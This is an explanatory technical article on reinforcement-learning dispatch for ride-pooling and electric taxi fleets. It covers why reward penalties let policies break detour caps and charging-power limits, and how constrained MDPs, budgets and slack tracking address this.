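# Why reinforcement-learning policies for routing and dispatch break hard operational limits, and how far constrained training and execution-time checks prevent it

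## Dispatch decisions and the limits they must respect

Dispatch is the task of deciding which vehicle serves which request. Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber, Lyft and DiDi use software for this, as do operators of shared minibuses and electric taxi fleets. A growing share of that software is built with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Its decisions must respect operational limits. A car has a fixed number of seats, a group of charging stations can draw only so much power, and passengers who share a ride for a lower fare still expect to arrive in a reasonable time. Learned dispatch software sometimes breaks such limits. How hard this is to prevent depends on what the software decides and what checking each limit requires.

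### What a dispatcher decides

*Reinforcement learning for ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022) divides a platform's work into several tasks. Matching assigns a passenger's request to an available driver. Repositioning sends idle vehicles to places where the operator expects requests. Ride-pooling lets passengers with separate requests share a vehicle, which complicates matching because occupied vehicles with free seats also count as available. Each time the dispatcher considers a new passenger for an occupied vehicle, it must work out a new route, update the travel times of everyone on board, and recheck seats, waiting times and detours.

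Route construction means choosing the order in which a vehicle visits its stops. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of requests. *Learning to Dial-a-Ride* (Jacobsen, Lischka and colleagues, 2026) gives it as (2n)!/2ⁿ for one vehicle with n requests, where each pickup must come before its drop-off. Three requests allow 90 orders, and five allow 113,400.

Large platforms usually match orders to drivers in batches. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at DiDi. At fixed intervals, the system collects the open orders and available drivers, discards pairs that break rules such as those on pickup distance and service area, and selects from the remaining pairs so that each order and each driver appears at most once. The GenMatch neural network makes this selection one pair at a time and, after each choice, removes every other pair that includes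 the chosen order or driver. Because the rules are applied before the network runs, the limits they enforce don't depend on what it has learned.

### Reinforcement learning in this setting

Reinforcement learning treats dispatch as a loop. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the action turned out. The policy is the learned rule that maps the current state of vehicles and requests to a dispatch or routing decision. Training adjusts the policy to increase the long-term reward, which Chouaki, Hörl and Puchinger (2025), in *A review on reinforcement learning methods for mobility on demand systems*, write as

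R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. An assignment that earns a high reward now may leave a car in a suburb with no passengers to pick up next, which lowers the later terms of the sum.

*RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026) describes an open-source simulator for pooled dispatch. Its state contains the clock, the waiting orders, and each vehicle's position, speed, free seats and current passengers. The action assigns each vehicle some of the waiting orders or none. Vehicles then move along their planned routes, new orders arrive at random, and the next step begins. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to the end of the period under study. For example, *L2R-EV* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) tests a learned method for electric ride-pooling on twelve Manhattan episodes, each with 100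 requests and 30 vehicles.

Route construction uses smaller steps. In Jacobsen and colleagues' work, each action selects the next stop, and the state contains one vehicle's location, battery level, passenger load and time, along with the requests already served. The policy builds routes one vehicle at a time and receives its reward only when the episode ends, so the effect of a poor early choice is mixed with the effects of every other choice.

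Some deployed systems use learning for only part of the dispatch decision. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DiDi uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-run value of having a driver in a given state, and a conventional matching algorithm uses those values to assign drivers to orders.

### Hard limits and preferences

A hard limit is an operational rule that every trip, vehicle or moment must satisfy, whatever the gain from breaking it. A preference is a quantity the operator wants to keep low or high but will trade against other things. For example, an operator must not put a fifth passenger in a car with four seats, whatever the fare, but may well accept a slightly longer pickup to serve one more request.

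In RideGym, an action may not assign a vehicle more passengers than it has free seats, but detours are discouraged only through the default reward. That reward adds revenue for each new order and subtracts a weighted amount for the extra minutes the order adds for passengers already on board. Under this reward, a detour can be any length if the new order brings in enough revenue.

Some studies treat as a hard limit what others treat as a preference. Pilot and Siddig (2025), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Ride-Hailing Fleet Control*, survey how researchers have handled waiting and detours. Some studies set a maximum waiting time. Yu and Shen (2020) set no maximum for waiting or detours and penalise both. For detours, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) set a latest drop-off time for every request and also penalise the delay. In their own model, Pilot and Siddig make waiting a hard limit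 and penalise detours, reasoning that pooled passengers pay less and that the penalty can represent a discount or compensation. They call the choice between constraint and penalty subjective, partly because customers differ in how much delay they tolerate.

That is a fair description of model building, but it makes results hard to compare. A policy that lets one passenger in fifty ride far too long fails in a study that caps detours but may do very well in one that penalizes them. Researchers also move rules between these categories when they train a policy. Jacobsen and colleagues formally require the fleet to serve every request. In training, they replace that requirement with a bonus for each request served, because the fleet may not have enough vehicles or battery charge to serve everyone. Seats, time windows and battery charge remain hard limits.

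### The detour cap

A detour cap is the longest ride time allowed to a pooled passenger. A common form combines a proportion with a fixed number of minutes. Kuehnel, Frawley and Lu (2025), in *Transportation Equity in On-Demand Mobility*, a simulation study from the ride-pooling operator MOIA and the Technical University of Berlin, use

allowed detour = max(α × direct ride time, β)

where the direct ride time is what the trip would take with no other passengers. The fixed term β protects pooling on short trips. The German association of transport companies, whose values the study adopts, proposes an α of 30 per cent in dense areas, 50 per cent in areas of medium density and 100 per cent in sparse ones, and treats five minutes as always acceptable. On a six-minute ride in a dense area, 30 per cent would leave less than two minutes for picking anyone else up, so the five minutes apply. The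 percentage takes over once the direct ride exceeds about 17 minutes.

Suppose rider A has a direct ride of 20 minutes in an area of medium density. The allowed detour is the larger of five minutes and half the direct ride, so A's ride may last up to 30 minutes. The dispatcher adds rider B, and A's ride grows to 27 minutes. A's slack, the unused part of the limit, is now 3 minutes. Adding rider C would lengthen the ride by another 6 minutes, to 33, and break the limit. C's detour would have fit if B's had not already used 7 of the 10 minutes allowed.

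When a limit is set as a multiple of trip time, its effect depends on which trip time is multiplied. Laupichler, Andre and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Dynamic Ride-Pooling Simulation*, allow a rider's trip to grow to α × (accepted trip time) + β, where the accepted time is the one in the offer the rider took. If A had accepted an offer of 27 minutes, α = 1.5 and β = 0 would permit 40.5 minutes for the same 20-minute journey. They chose this baseline because an earlier version measured from the direct trip time and still offered rides over the limit when nothing else was available. A rider who accepted one of these left the vehicle no room for any further detour.

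The effect of the cap also depends on whether it limits time on board or time of arrival. In the example of A, B and C, it limits time on board. Kuehnel and colleagues instead set a latest arrival time, equal to the request time plus the longest permitted wait, the direct ride time and the allowed detour. With a permitted wait of 25 minutes, the proposed value for medium density, a request from A at 8:00 gives a deadline of 8:55. A vehicle that collects A at 8:05 and takes 33 minutes arrives at 8:38, before the deadline, even though A has spent more than 30 minutes on board.

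### What it takes to check a limit

Seat capacity is the easiest limit to check because the dispatcher only needs to consider the action and the vehicle it concerns. A party of three cannot be assigned to a car with two free seats, whatever the rest of the fleet does. Pooling makes the check slightly more complicated because passengers get on and off along the way, so Laupichler and colleagues reject an insertion if the vehicle is already full on any leg between the new pickup and drop-off.

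The limit on total charging power applies to the fleet as a whole. In *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulate 1,000 electric taxis in New York with 150 charging stations of five plugs each. The stations share one grid connection, called a feeder, with a limit of 7,000 kW, which allows an average of only about 9 kW per vehicle when all 750 plugs are in use. A policy trained with a standard algorithm, and with no step to correct its decisions, reached a peak of roughly 14,465 kW, more than twice the limit. Preventing such an overload requires adding up the whole fleet's charging decisions before any of them takes effect, because the overload can't be detected from one vehicle's decision.

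Whether a vehicle meets its detour caps and time windows (the earliest and latest times for a pickup or drop-off) depends on the rest of its route. When the dispatcher assigns C to A's vehicle, nobody has ridden too long yet. The breach comes later, if A is still on board after 30 minutes. The vehicle can avoid it by dropping A off before turning towards C, so that A loses no time. Detour caps and time windows also interact. *The Dial-a-Ride Problem in Primary Care with Flexible Scheduling* (2021) describes a patient with a direct ride of 30 minutes, a maximum ride of 45 minutes and a drop-off window from 10:45 to 11:00. The pickup must then fall between 10:00 and 10:30, even though nobody set a pickup window.

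Dispatchers handle this by storing deadlines with the planned stops. In the method of *Fast, Exact and Scalable Dynamic Ridesharing* (2020), every stop has a latest arrival time, and the algorithm passes these times backwards along the route so that each stop's deadline also accounts for those of later stops. A single comparison at a stop then shows whether the vehicle can still reach all later stops on time. *Near-on-Demand Mobility. The Benefits of User Flexibility for Ride-Pooling Services* (2020) applies the same idea using a maximum allowable delay, set by whichever of the following stops can tolerate the least delay. In the example, B might be able to accept ten more minutes, but if the vehicle has yet to drop off A, who has only 3 minutes to spare, a 6-minute detour for C would make A late.

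Battery charge is one of the limits that apply to the rest of a route, because a vehicle with enough charge to reach its next stop may not have enough to reach a charger afterwards. At that stop it would be in a dead end, a state in which no limit has been broken yet but every way of continuing will break one.

### Measuring violations

The violation rate is the share of trips, routes or time steps that break a hard limit. The size of a violation is how far a trip or time step exceeds the limit, which is 3 minutes for A if the dispatcher adds C. The worst case is the largest violation. Studies of pooling often report the average detour, which does not measure any of these. The table shows three invented fleets, each carrying ten riders who, like A, have a direct ride of 20 minutes and a cap of 30.

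| Ride times in minutes | Average detour | Violation rate | Average excess among violations | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten riders at 27 | 7 min | 0% | none | none |
| Six at 23, and one each at 31, 32, 33 and 36 | 7 min | 40% | 3 min | 6 min |
| Nine at 24 and one at 54 | 7 min | 10% | 24 min | 24 min |

All three fleets have the same average detour. The fleet with the 54-minute ride has a lower violation rate than the one with four mild breaches, but a more severe worst case. All of these figures should appear alongside the share of requests served, because a dispatcher can avoid violations by turning passengers away.

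Public promises differ in the same way. Uber describes its pooled service, UberX Share, as designed to add 8 minutes to a trip on average, and does not guarantee arrival times. Another version of Uber's page adds that the app looks for further riders in a way that avoids adding more than 8 minutes. Both figures can hold exactly only if every ride gains exactly 8 minutes, so at least one must be an aim. The United States regulates how often overlong trips occur in paratransit, the door-to-door service that transit agencies must provide for people whose disabilities keep them from using regular buses and trains. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Paratransit as a Complement to Fixed Route Service*, prohibits patterns of service that include "substantial numbers of trips with excessive trip lengths". One very long ride would not by itself amount to such a pattern, and the rule excludes delays from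 traffic that nobody anticipated when scheduling the trip.

Even occasional violations of a power limit are unacceptable because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a single one can trip a feeder. Their episodes have 144 steps of five minutes, so one overloaded step gives a violation rate of 0.7 per cent. That rate would be excellent for a limit on detours, but the overload could still cut off power to the chargers. The constrained Markov decision process, the usual formal model for learning under limits, bounds expected cumulative cost.

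## Penalising violations in the reward

The simplest way to train a policy to respect a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes two common versions: subtracting a constant for each violation, and replacing the step's entire reward with a negative constant. In dispatch, the penalty can also grow with the size of the violation, for example by a fixed amount for each minute over a detour cap. These penalties don't need a new training algorithm, because the policy still maximises a single number. But a fixed penalty doesn't rule out violations, because the policy can still earn a higher total by breaking the limit if the reward it gains exceeds the penalty.

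### The break-even penalty

Take rider A again, whose ride may last 30 minutes and would last 33 if the dispatcher added C. Suppose that serving C earns 8 dollars and that the reward subtracts p dollars for each minute over the cap. Adding C then contributes

8 − 3p

to the reward, while turning C away contributes nothing. Breaking A's cap pays whenever p is below 8/3, or about 2.67 dollars a minute. A penalty of 3 dollars a minute makes the result −1, which is enough to protect A. If surge pricing lifts C's fare to 12 dollars, the threshold becomes 4 dollars a minute. The same assignment now yields 12 − 9 = 3 dollars, and the penalty that used to protect A no longer does.

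Surge pricing is one of several ways to cross the threshold. In the table, the penalty stays at 3 dollars a minute and one circumstance changes at a time.

| Circumstance | Gain from serving C | Penalty | Net | Break-even penalty per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fare, A 3 minutes over | 8.00 | 9.00 | −1.00 | 2.67 |
| Surge fare | 12.00 | 9.00 | +3.00 | 4.00 |
| C's destination adds 4 dollars in later fares | 12.00 | 9.00 | +3.00 | 4.00 |
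| A only 2 minutes over | 8.00 | 6.00 | +2.00 | 4.00 |
| Penalty counted 20 steps after the fare, discount factor 0.99 | 8.00 | 7.36 | +0.64 | 3.26 |

A per-minute penalty is least effective against small violations, because the penalty shrinks with the excess while the fare stays the same. At the ordinary fare, the penalty would have to exceed 48 dollars a minute to make a ten-second violation unprofitable. A flat penalty of 20 dollars per violation would deter every case in the table, but once A is over the cap, further delay adds no penalty. An operator can combine the two, but a large enough gain will still exceed the total penalty.

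OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test environments for safe learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay enough, reckless driving can be the better strategy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) estimated, for each of several published reward functions, how many kilometres per collision would make driving and staying put equally rewarding. It compared the results with estimates for American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. As an invented example, a reward of 1 point per kilometre and −50 per collision would favour driving even for a car that crashed every 60 kilometres. The paper rejects the defence that lenient penalties let a policy gather experience early in training, because the penalty would then have to rise as the policy improved, while the reward is supposed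 to define the task and should stay the same.

In theory, a large enough penalty removes the problem. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives conditions under which a finite penalty suffices, and the required size depends on the discounting, how the system behaves and any other terms in the reward. *CSPO* (2026), which discusses penalties on a policy's expected cost above a budget, notes that smooth penalties such as squares typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity. A squared penalty on excess minutes has this weakness because it is almost zero for the first few seconds over the limit.

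The right coefficient also depends on the scale of everything else in the reward. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), a program had to explore widely while avoiding holes. When the experimenters lowered the cost attached to a hole, they needed a larger coefficient to get similar results. A dispatch operator who changes fares without changing the penalty also shifts the balance between the two.

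### A detour price in Manhattan

In *Coordinating Ride-Pooling with Public Transit using Reward-Guided Conservative Q-Learning*, Hu, Dong and Li (2025) penalised each minute of delay beyond a 15-minute threshold. They simulated 600 pooled vehicles in the morning peak, each of which could take riders to their destinations or drop them at a subway station. A new rider adds 100 units to the reward plus 40 per kilometre, less 5 for each minute of waiting. Each minute of delay beyond the threshold subtracts 10. A 3-kilometre trip with a four-minute wait therefore adds 200 units, which equals the penalty for 20 minutes of delay beyond the threshold.

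The threshold applies to the combined delay of all riders assigned to a vehicle, so it is not a per-rider cap. Two riders who each lose 8 minutes incur a penalty for one minute, while a lone rider who loses 15 incurs none.

The trained policy served 92.2 per cent of orders with an average detour of 15.37 minutes, measured against a direct car ride and including time on the subway. Some riders therefore had detours longer than 15 minutes, but Hu and colleagues do not report how many. A baseline with a strict 15-minute limit averaged 10 minutes but served only 61.1 per cent of orders. The limit doesn't explain the whole gap, because the baseline also ignored future requests when it matched riders to vehicles.

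The same penalty can also produce different delays. When Hu and colleagues kept the penalty unchanged but required 30 per cent of orders to go directly to their destinations and retrained the policy, the average detour fell to 12.45 minutes and the service rate fell to 82.6 per cent.

### When the penalty is too large

If an operator responds by setting a very large penalty, the policy can avoid it by hardly pooling anyone. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 dollars per violation and uncertain traffic gives C's assignment a 2 per cent chance of making A late. The expected penalty is 20 dollars, against a fare of 8 dollars. Refusing an 8-dollar passenger therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the risk of a violation is above 0.8 per cent. Such caution may suit a limit on grid power, but with a detour cap it prevents a few late arrivals by leaving people without a ride.

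According to *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), which presents a learned ride-hailing system, too heavy a penalty on pickup delay can also lead a policy to avoid the penalty by rejecting distant passengers or holding requests indefinitely.

The operator can also penalise refusals. In *MOVI* (2018), a system for managing idle vehicles, a higher penalty on rejected requests lowered the rejection rate, but only to a floor, because some requests were too far from any idle vehicle. In pooling, a refusal penalty weakens the protection of passengers already on board. If the penalty for refusing C is 5 dollars, serving C is worth 13 dollars more than refusing, and the break-even penalty for A's delay rises from 2.67 to 4.33 dollars a minute. With a delay penalty of 3 dollars a minute, serving C yields −1 dollar and refusing yields −5, so the policy does better by making A late.

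Large penalties also make learning harder. Suppose pooled trips earn 8 dollars each and one in a hundred incurs the 1,000-dollar penalty. The true average is −2 dollars a trip, but a random batch of 100 trips has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no violation, which makes pooling appear to earn 8 dollars a trip. A batch with two violations averages −12 dollars. Training on such batches will push the policy towards pooling at one update and away from it at the next. *CSPO* describes this effect as amplified variance in the gradient, the estimated direction in which training should adjust the policy, and adds that large penalty coefficients can make policies overly conservative. A policy that incurs a few huge penalties early on may also stop exploring pooled trips before it has learned which ones are safe.

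Experiments on other tasks show the effects of setting penalties too low or too high. *ROSARL* (2023) trained a program to cross a grid containing lava, with penalties between 0 and −5 for entering the lava. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The penalty had to be larger when the program's movements were more random. This is a problem for dispatch, because random travel times also make a large penalty more likely to cause refusals. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared weights of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10 in a simulated highway task. At 0.001 the policy performed much as it did with no penalty, while the large weights brought its performance close to that of a method that permits no violations. A weight of 1 gave high reward, met the constraint and trained quickly, but a designer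 could not have identified it from the task's description.

### When a bus should leave its route

Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Flex-Route Transit for Smart Cities*, used a fixed penalty to decide when a bus should deviate from its route to pick up passengers on request. Their simulated service follows a two-mile route in Boston, with five fixed stops and two optional ones in each direction. Buses leave every ten minutes, and the timetable allows two spare minutes per trip for deviations. Before each optional stop, the policy chooses whether to deviate or continue.

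The reward is

−(riders skipped + w × schedule penalty)

where the schedule penalty is 4 if the bus reaches the next stop more than 1 minute late or more than 1.5 minutes early, and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 7 in the peak and 5 off-peak, so one late arrival costs as much as skipping 28 riders or 20. Both figures exceed the 10.8 riders that an average trip carries. Even so, the reward does not rule out lateness. Looking only at the next stop, a peak-hour deviation for one waiting rider is worthwhile if it adds less than a 1-in-28 chance of being late, or about 3.6 per cent. For two riders, the break-even risk doubles. A delay that persists to later stops incurs the penalty again, which makes the real threshold stricter. The penalty on early arrivals pulls the other way, since a bus that never deviates tends to run ahead of its timetable.

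Rodriguez and colleagues chose these weights so that the policy would deviate about as often as a rule modelled on current practice, 0.8 times per trip in the peak and 0.9 off-peak, which made the comparison fair. They did not base the weights on an estimate of how a late bus affects its passengers. Over 50 simulation runs, the learned policy raised the on-time rate by 4 per cent in the peak and 6 per cent off-peak. It accepted 3.4 per cent more requests in the peak and 0.7 per cent fewer off-peak. Both the penalty and a separate rule contributed to these results. The separate rule prevented deviations when a bus was already more than two minutes late.

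The on-time rate counts individual trips, so it comes close to a violation rate for the timetable, although it covers only arrivals at the last stop. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the 90th-percentile wait for fixed-stop riders fell by 5 per cent in the peak and 8 per cent off-peak. They set no cap on how long a deviation may delay a passenger on board, and they don't report how many passengers had long delays.

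### When to match pooled riders

Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A timely match for ride-hailing and ride-pooling services*, trained a policy to decide when to run the matching algorithm. Waiting a few more seconds allows better pairs because more requests come in, but it also delays everyone already waiting. Each second, the policy either waits or triggers a fixed procedure that pairs passengers with compatible routes and assigns each pair to a driver. The reward is minus a weighted sum of the time passengers spend unmatched, the time drivers take to reach them, and the detour delay from sharing. A long detour for one passenger lowers the reward but does not rule out the pair.

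In simulations of Manhattan's morning peak, the policy reduced the average detour delay to 60.7 seconds, from 113.1 seconds with matching every 20 seconds. Average total waiting, which includes the detour, fell from 427.0 to 337.8 seconds. These are large improvements, but the published comparison includes only averages and their standard errors. The standard errors measure uncertainty about each average, not how many passengers had long detours.

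The study also shows how a policy can learn to postpone decisions even when delay is penalised. Bao and colleagues first trained without additional guidance, and in ordinary ride-hailing the policy kept waiting and matched no one. They attribute this to sparse rewards. The penalties for pickup and detours arrive together when the policy triggers a match, while waiting incurs only a small penalty each second, so the policy gets little information about whether waiting is improving the eventual match. Returns in the pooled version collapsed similarly.

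Their remedy, potential-based reward shaping, adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is the negative of the estimated total pickup and detour time if matching happened now. Waiting therefore increases the reward immediately when it makes better pairs available. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the last and first values. A correction at the final step removes that difference, so every policy's total reward is unchanged. Shaping helped the policy learn the trade-off in the original reward, but it cannot correct a penalty that was set too low, because it does not change which policy is best.

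### Where a price is appropriate

A penalty suits a limit that expresses a preference, such as a limit on detours, which Pilot and Siddig price as a form of compensation. If a platform refunds pooled passengers 1 dollar for each minute beyond the promised ride time, and passengers consider this fair, then accepting a longer detour when another passenger will pay more is the intended result. Zhao and colleagues treat extra travel time as a measure of passenger satisfaction, which may affect whether customers return. For goals like these, it is sensible to report average delay and some measure of how unevenly it is distributed.

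Penalties also avoid the abrupt cutoff of a cap. A 30-minute cap allows a ride of 29 minutes and 59 seconds but forbids one two seconds longer, even if refusing it leaves someone without transport. Rodriguez and colleagues' weights let a transit agency favour punctuality for commuters and convenience for evening passengers without redesigning the service.

The argument for penalising violations in the reward fails when no fare would justify the violation, such as overloading a feeder or exceeding the maximum ride time promised to a passenger. The designer must then guess a penalty, train the policy and find out afterwards how often it breaks the limit. OpenAI proposes choosing an acceptable violation rate first and adjusting the penalty during training to meet it.

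## What constrained reinforcement learning promises

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the operator set a limit on total violations instead of a penalty for each one. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit. The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

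### The formal definition

A Markov decision process describes the loop of states, actions and rewards mathematically. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own budget. For a detour cap, the cost C can be 1 at the moment a passenger's ride exceeds the cap and 0 otherwise. With one cost and a budget d, the problem is to

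maximise E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

subject to E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value, an average over everything random: the starting state, the policy's random choices, and later requests and travel times. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give an equivalent definition that minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. They mention routing in telecommunication networks and scheduling hospital admissions as applications.

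A solution guarantees that the expected cumulative cost is at most d and that no other policy that meets this limit has a higher expected reward, but it guarantees nothing about any particular trip, hour or day. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and say that those based on expected values concern "averaged" safety.

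Discounting also gives later violations less weight. With γ = 0.99, a grid overload in the last step of a 144-step episode counts about 0.24 times as much as one in the first step. A budget that allows one overload at the start of the episode therefore allows four at the end. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below set γ to 1 for costs, so that every violation counts equally.

### Average and individual compliance

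Suppose a platform serves 100,000 trips a day and sets a budget of 1,000 broken detour caps, or 1 per cent of trips. A fifth of its trips take place at peak hours. The policy breaks the cap on 5 per cent of peak trips and on no others:

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0% = 1%

The policy meets the budget even though all 1,000 affected passengers travel at peak. Someone who commutes by pooled ride twice a day for ten working days has a 64 per cent chance of at least one ride over the cap, if the trips are independent. Training tends to concentrate violations at peak because each one uses the same amount of budget, but breaking a cap earns more reward when requests are plentiful.

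Because a CMDP can have several costs, the operator could set one budget of 1 per cent for peak trips and another for the rest. That would protect peak riders as a group, but all the remaining violations might fall on trips from one suburb. The operator could add budgets for each hour and neighbourhood, but each group would then have few trips from which to estimate its violation rate.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed a similar concentration in a simulated double pendulum. They designed the task so that reducing the safety cost made good performance harder, and trained policies with two standard CMDP methods. The policies favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average safety cost met the budget, but individual runs varied widely, and some resembled those of a policy trained without a constraint.

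Averages over time have the same weakness. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that meeting a limit on average over the steps of an episode is necessary but not sufficient for safety throughout the episode. A policy can meet the limit on average and still overload the feeder once in every episode.

The choice of cost also matters, because a limit on average use can be met even when use exceeds that level at individual steps. Chen and colleagues study problems made up of many nearly independent parts that share a resource, much as electric taxis share a feeder. The original problem limits total use at every step, but the CMDP version limits only the expected discounted average, so each part can be solved separately. If the cost were the power drawn, then ignoring discounting, a fleet that drew 14,000 kW half the time and nothing otherwise would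 satisfy an average limit of 7,000 kW. Chen and colleagues treat the CMDP as a relaxation of the problem with the hard limit, so its optimal objective value is a lower bound for any policy that respects that limit. In their queue-scheduling experiments, they obtained policies comparable to or better than the best existing ones.

### What a budget implies about bad days

Markov's inequality converts a limit on an average into a limit on a probability. For a total cost that is never negative and has an expected value of at most d,

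P(total cost ≥ a) ≤ d/a

With the platform's budget of 1,000 violations a day, the probability of 2,000 or more is at most 50 per cent, and the probability of 10,000 or more is at most 10 per cent. The probability of 100,000, which means a violation on every trip of the day, is at most 1 per cent. A policy could meet the budget by keeping every cap on 99 days and breaking every cap on the hundredth, so a tighter bound would need more information about how violations vary from day to day.

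The inequality is more useful when the budget is well below one violation per episode. Setting a = 1 shows that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this bound to replace a limit on the probability with a limit on the expected number. To limit the chance of an overload to 0.1 per cent a day, an operator could set a budget of 0.001 overloaded steps a day.

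This budget may be stricter than necessary. If every overload lasts six steps, an average of 0.001 overloaded steps a day means an overload on one day in 6,000, when the operator would have accepted one in 1,000. For this reason, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the expected number of violations is not equivalent to limiting the probability of any violation. They also give a formula for how much discounting weakens the guarantee. By that formula, when γ is 0.99, a budget meant to keep the probability of any violation over 144 steps below 1 per cent guarantees only that it stays below about 2.2 per cent. A smaller budget restores the intended guarantee.

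### A budget of zero

A CMDP can express a hard limit if the cost is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, and the budget is zero. The total cost is then the number of violations. Because that number is never negative, its average can be zero only if there are no violations with probability one. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) uses this construction to rewrite limits on individual states and actions as a limit on cumulative cost.

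Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for discounted costs in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In a deterministic setting, the discounted cost from a state is zero exactly when the policy never breaks the limit from there, because discounting still gives every violation some positive weight. Ganai and colleagues nevertheless consider CMDPs a poor fit for hard limits, because the designer usually chooses a budget above zero. That is a fair objection to common practice, but the definition of a CMDP allows a budget of zero.

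Many theoretical results on constrained training assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy whose expected number of violations is strictly below the budget. No policy can average fewer than zero violations, so the condition fails when the budget is zero, and those results don't apply.

The margin appears in the usual bound on the multiplier, the adjustable price on violations. Chen and colleagues give a bound which, for a reward and a single limit, amounts to

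optimal multiplier ≤ (highest possible reward − reward of a cautious policy) / margin of the cautious policy

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) uses a bound of the same form. Suppose no policy can earn more than 100,000 dollars a day, and a policy that never pools earns 60,000 and breaks no caps. The multiplier is then at most 40 dollars per violation if the budget is 1,000 violations, 4,000 dollars if it is 10, and 40,000 dollars if it is 1. If the budget is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

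*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that switches the multiplier between 0 and (L + 1)/ρ, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. The algorithm's bound on the reward lost during learning grows in proportion to 1/ρ. Its bound on violations doesn't contain ρ, but the algorithm can't run when ρ is zero, because the multiplier would be infinite.

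Stradi and colleagues also use a stricter measure than many earlier studies, because in theirs a cautious episode cannot offset an earlier one that exceeded the budget. But they measure each policy's expected cost, so violations can still average out within an episode.

*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) studies learning from data that another policy collected. It shows that for some problems that don't satisfy Slater's condition, no method can ensure zero violation. This is a worst-case result, and a particular dispatch problem may be much easier.

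### Why the multiplier can still be finite

A CMDP with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. Each variable is the discounted share of time the policy spends taking a given action in a given state. Altman showed that strong duality holds in this case, so penalising violations at the right rate gives the same optimal value as imposing the limit. If some policy meets the limit, linear-programming theory also guarantees a finite optimal multiplier, even with a zero budget.

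The required price can still be high and hard to guess. Suppose, as before, that rider C pays 8 dollars and has a 2 per cent chance of making rider A late. A zero budget requires the policy to refuse C, which it will do only if the price is above 400 dollars per violation. If the chance of lateness is 0.1 per cent, the price must exceed 8,000 dollars.

In the linear program, a zero budget forces the share of time spent on any action with a positive cost to zero. The equations that link each state to the next then also exclude actions that might lead to a state where every available action has a positive cost, so the program needs no separate rule to avoid these dead ends.

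Solving the program directly is impractical for a fleet. Thirty vehicles in 100 zones can be arranged in 10⁶⁰ ways, before counting passengers and requests, and solving the program also requires the probability of every transition. Learning methods avoid this by estimating from samples, but they lose the exact guarantee.

### Carrying slack in the state

Wachi and colleagues describe several requirements that are stricter than a limit on expected cumulative cost.

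| Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Expected cost within a limit at every time step | A few severe violations, if most trips at that time have none |
| Probability of any violation in an episode at most δ | Any number of violations, of any size, in a share δ of episodes |
| Cumulative cost within the budget with probability one | Any use of the budget, but never more than the budget |
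| Cost within the limit at every step with probability one | No violations |

Requiring cumulative cost to stay within a budget with certainty is equivalent to limiting the cost at every step to whatever remains of the budget. For a detour cap, the budget is the allowed detour, and what remains of it is the passenger's slack.

Once rider B has joined, rider A has only 3 of the original 10 minutes of slack left, so the policy must refuse rider C, who would use 6. It can do this reliably only if the state includes A's remaining slack. Otherwise it can't distinguish A's vehicle from one in the same place whose passenger still has all 10 minutes, and it must treat C's request the same way for both.

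*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves that policies that don't track the damage so far can be inadequate. In its example, going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If the limit is three units, the best plan is to go left three times and then right. A policy that doesn't track damage can't follow this plan, and can guarantee staying within the limit only by going right immediately.

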